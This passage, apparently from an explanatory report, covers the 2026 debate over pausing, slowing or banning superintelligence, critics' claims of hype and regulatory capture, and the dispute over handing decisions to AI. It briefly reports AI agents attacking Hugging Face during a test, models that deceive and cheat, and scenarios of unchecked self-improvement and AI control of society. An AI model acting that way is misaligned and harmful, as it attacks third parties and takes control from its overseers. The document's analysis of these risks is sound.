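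The executives' position moved quickly in 2026, but always stopped short of a prohibition. In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In June, Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", which is less than the headline suggests. Amodei's essay of September 12 then called for an actual slowdown, in three steps:

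- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with "ongoing, employee-like access", check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News gives his examples in order of difficulty: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then tests before release, and hardest of all a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

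*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Hassabis approved of the direction but added that "the details need working through". In these replies, none of the three asked governments to ban superintelligence. Outside evaluators can make a company's promise to slow down believable, but the company can admit them and still develop AI as fast as before.

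Amodei opposed the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, and still thinks he was right. He writes that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying because they can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. His comparison raises a problem for his plan, since nobody knows whether a superintelligence would resemble today's models any more closely than humans resemble bacteria.

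Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He comes closest to a prohibition on what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to prevent this with speed limits. Companies would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day limit as an experiment. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

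Häggström calculates that 14-day waiting periods would add up to 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. On the same assumption, the proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days, which approaches the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. Häggström compares the plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

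Other campaigners were also dissatisfied. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed calls for pacing but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), its policy director, Mark Brakel, asked for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. After Amodei's second essay, safety experts warned in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that his proposed legislation would still allow dangerous progress. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge that popular YouTube creators promote, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements" rather than a prohibition.

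Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combined two of these approaches in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, which goes further than the Statement. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place.

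| Proposal | Type | What it would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause | Training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Prohibition | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 (Fortune; Barrett) | Permanent ban and pause | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | No end to the ban; the pause ends with new federal rules |
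| First essay, September 2026 (Amodei) | Slowdown | No development as such | No fixed term |
| Second essay, November 2026 (Amodei) | Slowdown | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days by law at first; 14 days at Anthropic now |

### Can governments define, check and enforce a ban?

A law against superintelligence would have to define it, and the campaigners' definitions differ. In the press release, Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks", while the Statement's introduction uses "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at three quarters of cognitive tasks would meet the first definition but not the second.

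To avoid this difficulty, the Sanders and Casar bill also bans "precursors", meaning systems with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors, in their own press release, credit today's models with automating research to build smarter AI. The bill would therefore outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

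Proponents can reply that a ban has to cover earlier systems, because a law that applies only once a superintelligence exists comes too late. If a failure would be irreversible, this argument justifies a broad law, but the law must still be clear, since an engineer who risks prison needs to know what "greatly accelerate" means. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. Even this bill would need to define what counts as recursive self-improvement because, as Amodei notes, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and few people would want to ban that.

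Inspectors also have to be able to detect violations. ABC News quotes Amodei's comparison with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but a data center that trains a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one that serves customers. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledges that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately.

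Yudkowsky and Soares would start by monitoring AI chips. Only a few firms can make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them use enough electricity to be hard to hide. They suggest international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. This would be intrusive. Better algorithms could also let a smaller cluster do the same work, so they want to restrict research into more efficient methods too. But a ban is in one respect easier to check than a slowdown. An inspector enforcing a ban must find out whether a large training run is happening. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, the inspector must know what employees and AI agents do with a model inside the company. The embedded evaluators he proposes could do either job.

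The objection that American officials and investors raise most readily is competition from China. On the day Amodei's first essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that adversaries would catch up if American companies slowed down. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's concession that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. If that lead is six months, democracies cannot gain the year or two Amodei wants without Beijing's agreement. In January, Amodei had written of authoritarian countries, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop."

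Proponents reply that no country can win a race to build a machine that nobody can control. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a Chinese superintelligence would kill people in Beijing as surely as in Washington, so both governments have the same reason to sign a treaty and watch each other for violations. They could do this without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles. But they would have to agree about the danger. A government that believed the risk of extinction was 2%, and that the winner would dominate the world, might still decide to race.

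## The case that the alarm is exaggerated or serves other interests

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes his complaint about "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China. Critics on the left who oppose Trump on almost everything else also suspect that someone benefits from the fear, but they suspect the AI companies, which look more powerful when people believe their products could end the world.

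### A political weapon that helps China

In the same series of posts, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. Taken literally, the posts clash, because a harmless technology needs no guardrail. A more charitable reading is that Trump accepts that companies may misbehave but thinks a president can deal with them without new laws. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change and the Russia investigation.

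Later that day Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. He said that resistance to AI helped people who did not want it to happen, possibly "political people" or China, and he called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He offered no evidence that China had encouraged the warnings, but his argument does not depend on China's involvement. If AI is worth as much as oil, a country that slows down alone loses wealth and power to its rivals, whatever the campaigners intended.

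Huang agreed with Trump on the phone but was more careful in the rest of the interview. Scribner's *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026) reports that Huang called predictions that the world will end "not grounded in science", but praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should pause if they feel they are out of control. Huang thinks the panic has created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. At another conference the next day, he said AI safety needs no new legislation (澎湃新闻, *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天*, 2026).

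Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued on September 16 that companies might police themselves because people will not use AI agents that ignore their instructions, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will lose customers. This incentive is real, but customers can only punish failures they notice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no customers.

David Sacks, a technology investor, has developed the political argument furthest. He was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology (*David Sacks is done as AI czar*, 2026). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026). He had blamed that pessimism in November 2025 on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network of rich donors who had paid for a public relations campaign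 against AI.

Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a moratorium. Roytburg (2025) summarizes her findings in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use data and reason to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

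The funding is concentrated, and Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organization, did not deny its role. But the billion dollars also paid for technical research, so it cannot all be counted as spending on publicity. The poll is even weaker evidence, because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the donors talk about. If the donors' money had created the public's distrust, the public would probably share the donors' fears.

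Basu reports that in September 2026 Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also called Coxon's resignation "orchestrated". The advance notice to the press and the reported work of a public relations firm give that charge some support. An election plot by Democrats is harder to reconcile with the fact that Ted Cruz, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck are also alarmed.

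*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also reports a technical argument from Sacks, that competition and open-source models are producing many specialized agents instead of one superintelligence that leaves every rival behind. He argues that if several developers stay close in capability, no single system can seize control, and people can use some systems to check others. This is a good objection to the older scenario of one machine improving itself in secret, but it does less to answer the swarm of cooperating agents that attacked Hugging Face. Developers also cite competition as the reason they cannot stop development.

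### Godlike AI as a sales pitch

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that hopeful and fearful predictions about superintelligence serve the same purpose. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), he calls them "politics masked as predictions". If a technology could save or destroy humanity, he argues, the few people who understand it become indispensable. They can ask investors for enormous sums and governments for a say in the rules, and ordinary complaints about their companies start to look petty.

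O'Sullivan argues that superintelligence gives governments an excuse to neglect harms they could act on now. He points to Amazon's warehouse workers, who follow handheld devices that calculate their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and to content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch footage of child abuse to train the filters that protect everyone else. He also cites Boxtown, a largely Black neighborhood of Memphis, where Musk's AI company releases between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Experiments have so far found no such distraction among readers, but they cannot measure what legislatures focus on.

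O'Sullivan's best case study is the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put humanity ahead of profit, fired him over doubts about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and board members had resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with the interests of capital. But the episode also shows how little the board could restrain the company, which would make someone who fears superintelligence more alarmed.

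Two of his other points hold up less well. He observes that forecasters have long placed human-level AI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify investment but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Musk and Hassabis now give dates within about three years, so the public will soon be able to check their predictions. He also complains that President Biden's executive order on AI imposed its strictest requirements on very powerful future models. But Trump had revoked that order almost a year before the essay appeared, so fear of superintelligence had produced little lasting federal law.

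O'Sullivan's remedies include two that many supporters of a prohibition would accept: proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. He says his remedies do not depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives. His main worry is that authority will pass to AI companies rather than to the machines.

Scholars made this criticism long before ChatGPT. In 2016 the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli wrote in e-flux that people imagine minds in machines "as a substitute for confronting more fundamental political issues". Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents them as threats. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that enthusiasts and doomsayers share an inflated idea of what the technology can do.

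Cal Newport, a computer scientist, also thinks the idea is inflated, but he does not think the companies are pretending. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written the day after the Anthropic researchers' posts, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models will not be enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a way to avoid technical details. He argues that the belief itself does the damage. He says OpenAI removed restrictions from ordinary software agents and released many of them behind poor safeguards because it wanted a high score on a hacking test. Newport compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway, hoping one will finish the course without crashing. He expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than extinction, and wants governments to intervene.

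Two months later, METR reported that AI agents were speeding up Anthropic's research. This counts against Newport's dismissal of self-improvement, but it does not prove that self-improvement leads to superintelligence. His account of the Hugging Face attack holds whether or not it does, because a company can behave recklessly in pursuit of a goal it will never reach.

Other critics on the left want governments to use the powers they already have. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) calls the coverage a misdirection from what it says are American regulators that "no longer function". *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) asks why lawmakers do not simply apply existing laws, and suggests that the companies may really want to slow down because they are spending so quickly.

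### Regulatory capture

Economists speak of regulatory capture when an industry controls the rules that ought to restrain it. Suppose a required safety audit costs $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even if the audit did nothing for safety. Large AI companies have long been suspected of this motive, and the suspicion became common after Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to require licenses for the most powerful models.

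The investor Marc Andreessen explained it that year with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans ended legal competition. The Baptists in the story may be sincere. Andreessen, who finances start-ups, later claimed that under Biden's policy new AI companies were "not going to be allowed to exist". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, revived the remark when Sacks pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic.

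On the left, the antitrust writer Matt Stoller shares the worry. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), he argues that the nearer danger is letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it. He first published the essay on September 11, the day before Amodei proposed that the leading companies agree on common standards.

Trump's posts contain an apparently unintended argument against this suspicion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Executives who ask for rules that would ruin their companies are probably not doing it for profit. Profit would explain the request if the rules protected their companies from competitors, but an opponent cannot consistently claim that the same rule would do both.

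Sacks said that if the companies think superintelligence is dangerous, they could agree not to build it, and that they should not pretend their motive is altruistic, according to 아이뉴스24's *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, turned this into a slogan about not needing Washington's permission. The companies can reply that antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on limits, and that no such agreement would bind Chinese developers. Neither reply explains why each company's own voluntary steps have been so small.

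### Do the speakers mean it?

Warners and critics disagree most directly about whether the people who issue the warnings believe them. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Evidence | If they believe it | If it is marketing | If they want favorable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private documents | The same fears in private as in public | Alarm in public, calm in private | Efforts to spare their own products |
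| Statements before a product | Fears older than anything to sell | Alarm that begins with sales | Alarm that begins when lawmakers take an interest |
| Forgone money | Some people give up income | Nobody gives up much | Companies accept costs that hurt rivals more |
| Timing | Warnings follow events in the research | Warnings peak before a share offering, then fade | Warnings peak while lawmakers draft rules |
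| Continued building | Only if stopping alone seems useless, and with requests for limits on everyone | Full speed, with vague promises | Full speed, with support for rules that newcomers cannot meet |

The private documents mostly support the view that the alarm was sincere. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In 2017, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever reminded both men of their shared fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". These emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They show that the writers expected very powerful AI and feared that a rival would control it, which is not quite the same as fearing extinction.

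In 2016 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that publishing the company's research was the right strategy for "recruitment purposes", and that it could share less later. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine reported this in June 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and calling for regulation. OpenAI's position on GPT-3 is consistent with a sincere fear of future models, but also with wanting rules mainly for others.

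Several people warned about AI before they had an AI product to sell. In 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Legg gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. They could not have been marketing a product, but such warnings could still have promoted a company. DeepMind already needed investors, and Altman's warning of February 2015 came only months before he helped to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's warnings are harder to explain as marketing, since his institute has never sold an AI model.

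Forgone money is hard to interpret as evidence of sincerity, except in individual cases such as Coxon's unvested shares. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which sounds like a costly decision. But according to 아이뉴스24, The New York Times had reported in June that the company was considering a delay because of its valuation. Pirate Wires (2026) estimates that owners of AI company shares have pledged shares worth well over $100 billion to philanthropy. People who invented a danger to get rich would be unlikely to give so much away, but a donor who wants to fund AI safety research still benefits from a high share price.

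On September 14, the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, questioned the timing of the warnings. 澎湃新闻 lists four claims he made: that language models will never become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down; that a slowdown favors established companies as competitors close in; that companies need hype to sell shares to the public, and "too powerful to be safe" is hype; and that talk of safety gives cover to companies whose growth is slowing and whose share offerings seem to be delayed. The last two claims would let Burry dismiss a company's warning whether it went ahead with its offering or postponed it, as hype in the first case and an excuse in the second.

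The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had given similar warnings, yet OpenAI postponed its offering while Anthropic, according to the Associated Press, sold shares to the public on November 19. Amodei published his second essay, which proposed legal speed limits, after the sale. This counts against the simplest theory, that warnings stop once investors have paid, although Anthropic still has a share price to protect. The July break-ins explain the timing of September's warnings at least as well as the offerings do.

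AI developers keep building the technology they warn about. Anthropic, for example, agreed to $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months, for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, 澎湃新闻 reports. This looks like the best evidence that the warnings are insincere, but someone who sincerely fears the technology might also keep building if rivals would carry on regardless. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this predicament. Someone in that position would also ask outsiders to restrain everyone, as developers have done. Ordinary staff as well as executives signed the July statement on pacing. Notebookcheck lists Meta's chief scientist among the signatories, although Zuckerberg prefers to rely on the market.

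虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission in its corporate documents, and that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause the training of stronger models under certain conditions. Competition might explain Anthropic's decision, but OpenAI's is harder to excuse, because deleting a word from a mission statement doesn't help a company get ahead of its rivals.

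Sincere belief fits the evidence best for the researchers and for those who spoke early, and marketing alone fits worst. The companies' conduct shows signs of both fear and commercial calculation. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects Coxon's conclusions, grants in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but accuses an organized movement of staging his resignation.

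### Why motives do not settle the forecast

In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. He gained nothing by saying so and evidently meant it, but five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. Self-interested people can also be right. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, the largest producer of CFC gases, endorsed international limits on them. European competitors suspected that it wanted to sell its own substitutes, but the gases were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont's example also partly answers Trump's question about industries that ask for regulation.

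A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. If a company would issue the same warning to help sell its products whether or not the danger was real, a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should neither raise nor lower that estimate. If a sincere researcher would be alarmed in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 40% of cases where it is not, the researcher's warning doubles the odds, and the reader's estimate should rise to about 9.5%.

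Sincerity can even make a warning less informative. Goertzel says that Coxon belonged to a movement worried about AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone already convinced of the danger will probably stay convinced whatever he sees inside, so his alarm is weaker evidence about the two companies than a former skeptic's would be. For the same reason, agreement among a hundred colleagues who have read and discussed the same books is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their views independently.

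People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the day of Trump's call, as investors worried that AI companies would spend less, so Huang would have reason to call the fears unscientific even if they were sound. Fortune (2026) reported in May that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI. Gizmodo notes that Sacks's investment firm financed a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors while he advised the White House, though he and the firm say they have sold much of their AI holdings. 虎嗅网 suspects that Trump wanted to protect data centers from voters angry about electricity prices before the midterm elections. These interests don't refute Huang's claim that companies can be both fast and safe, or Sacks's claim that competition will prevent any one system from taking over. Whether those claims are right depends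 on how AI agents behave when unmonitored and how far they can speed up their own development. Outside evaluators can measure both if the companies give them access.

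## The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

Even if outside evaluators found that a superintelligent system reliably did what people intended, somebody would still have to settle which decisions to leave to it. Most people who want a ban and most who dismiss the danger agree that machines should not run society, but disagree about whether it could happen. Some people who work on AI, however, favor at least a partial handover, meaning the deliberate transfer of decisions from people to AI systems. In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies quarreled publicly about such a handover.

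### From a car to a country

The argument for handover starts from cases where human error kills:

1. In some field, AI makes demonstrably better decisions than people.
2. Worse decisions in that field cost lives.
3. Nobody should let people die just to keep a worse decision-maker in charge.
4. So it is wrong to refuse to let AI decide in that field.

According to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), proponents like to use the example of self-driving cars. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars killed a quarter as many people per mile as human drivers do, each year of delay in replacing every human driver would lead to about 30,000 avoidable deaths. Anyone who insisted on driving would endanger pedestrians as well as themselves.

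The cars' record would also be fairly easy to check. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive, so 250 million miles of human driving would lead to three deaths on average, with only a 5% chance of none. A fleet that covered that distance without killing anyone would very probably be safer than human drivers. Everyone agrees that a death is a failure, crashes come to light at once, and the maker can withdraw a bad version of the software.

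To extend this reasoning to government, proponents need two more premises. The first is that governing has as clear a standard of success as driving. A passenger chooses the destination and the car finds the route, but much of politics consists of choosing goals. A government with $10 billion to spend could build hospitals, cut taxes or protect a forest. An AI might predict the effects of each choice far better than a finance ministry does, but people would still have to decide how many hospital beds a forest is worth. The second premise is that only results matter when people decide who should govern them. Proponents don't need this premise for cars, because few people think the pleasure of driving outweighs a pedestrian's life.

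A society could drift into government by AI even if nobody defended either premise. A health service might let AI schedule its operations, and later divide up its budget. The tax office, the police and the army might follow, each for a good reason. After thirty such steps, ministers would control very little, although no parliament had voted for that. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI policy, describes this danger in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), writing that people can be losing power even while they still vote for their representatives.

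### Resignation among developers

Many developers seem to expect a handover without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recalls talking to a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no alternative to its rule once it existed. His greatest fear was that everyone might die. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, was struck by how casually he spoke.

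The blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against stopping unilaterally, is more willing to defend handing decisions to AI. He describes several kinds of handover, and Teslo thinks he prefers one he calls "God", in which people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent. She also cannot see what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have consented.

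Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. Teslo is a newcomer, and her estimate may be too high because people with startling opinions are easy to remember. But Ball, who works inside the industry and also dislikes the attitude of resignation she describes, supports her account of it.

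In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, Ball said that the industry has largely accepted that AI will surpass people and increasingly control companies and governing bodies, a view he called the "silent consensus," according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," and did not accuse his colleagues of approving of it. On November 18, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

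Ball rejects the consensus partly on moral grounds ("I reject the forfeiture of human primacy") and partly on evidence. He argues that someone who shared the consensus five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which may replace managers and officials much faster than today's systems replace clerks.

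Ball admitted in the lecture that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies started to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." If one retailer lets AI set prices and order stock within seconds, while another waits for managers to approve each decision and its goods become 5% more expensive as a result, customers will slowly move to the first. Handover can happen this way without anyone believing in it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks this already describes the past few decades. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Being Against Handoverism*, he writes that organizations, whatever their original goals, end up bringing the machine future about faster and giving more of themselves to it.

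### What the executives said in November

Early in the month, Altman wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reports that he also opposed a future in which people do whatever AI systems consider worth rewarding. He named nobody, but the phrase closely resembles a passage in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei imagined AI systems distributing resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans".

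On November 18, the day Ball's essay appeared, Altman told a New York Times interviewer that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on November 22, two days after an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every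 field. *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (IANS, 2026) reports that he also criticized the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left.

Mills published her report in Axios early on November 25. Unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that summed up the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

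For Amodei's own views Mills relied on his public remarks:

- In February 2026 he said in an interview with The New York Times that people would want to "turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake, and that society would need time to adapt.
- That same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would take the professor's place in research, leading projects and "ordering humans or other AI systems around".
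- *Machines of Loving Grace* described the economy of AI-given rewards as one possible future, and added that the AI's judgments could derive from human values.

Mills also reported his view that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people would make worse decisions than AI. That view rules out the simplest argument for handover, that AI should decide because it would decide better.

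Amodei replied on X within hours that he did not believe in surrendering human free will and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but distinguished this from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view on these tasks was "mixed", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, because automation could save many lives but some uses might have to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing jobs.

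An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its report, that the report "speaks for itself", and that Axios had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Mills's sources and Amodei may both be telling the truth. The sources described what some employees think about handing over authority, and a chief executive's denial cannot establish their views. Amodei also denied a stronger claim than the sources had made, because "free will" came from the headline and from critics who warned of a slippery slope.

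The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction reasonably well. For example, an AI that runs a laboratory still works for people who can close it. The passage about rewards fits worst, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he had presented it as a possibility, not a plan. Connor Williams thinks that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Zvi Mowshowitz checked the denial against the public statements he could find and judged it consistent with them. He also suspects that the reference to "top AI executives" in Mills's article mostly reflects a claim that OpenAI likes to spread.

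### Why better decisions might not be enough

Opponents of handing decisions to superintelligent AI argue that better results alone would not give it the right to rule. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, even though her doctor knows far more medicine, because the life is hers. Amodei has similarly said that government by AI, like autocracy, might decide faster, but that speed would not justify giving up self-determination.

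The comparison with the patient is imperfect because political choices also affect people who voted against them. If a town insists on human ambulance dispatchers who are slower than AI, some of those who die waiting will have wanted the AI. A supporter of democracy can answer that these people had a vote and could try to change the rule. That answer depends on the rule being open to change, and a handover to AI is harder to change than most policies.

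If a majority voted to hand decisions to superintelligent AI, the handover would be legitimate when it began, but those voters could not consent for people voting decades later. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports Altman's fear that humans would not regain control once they lost it.

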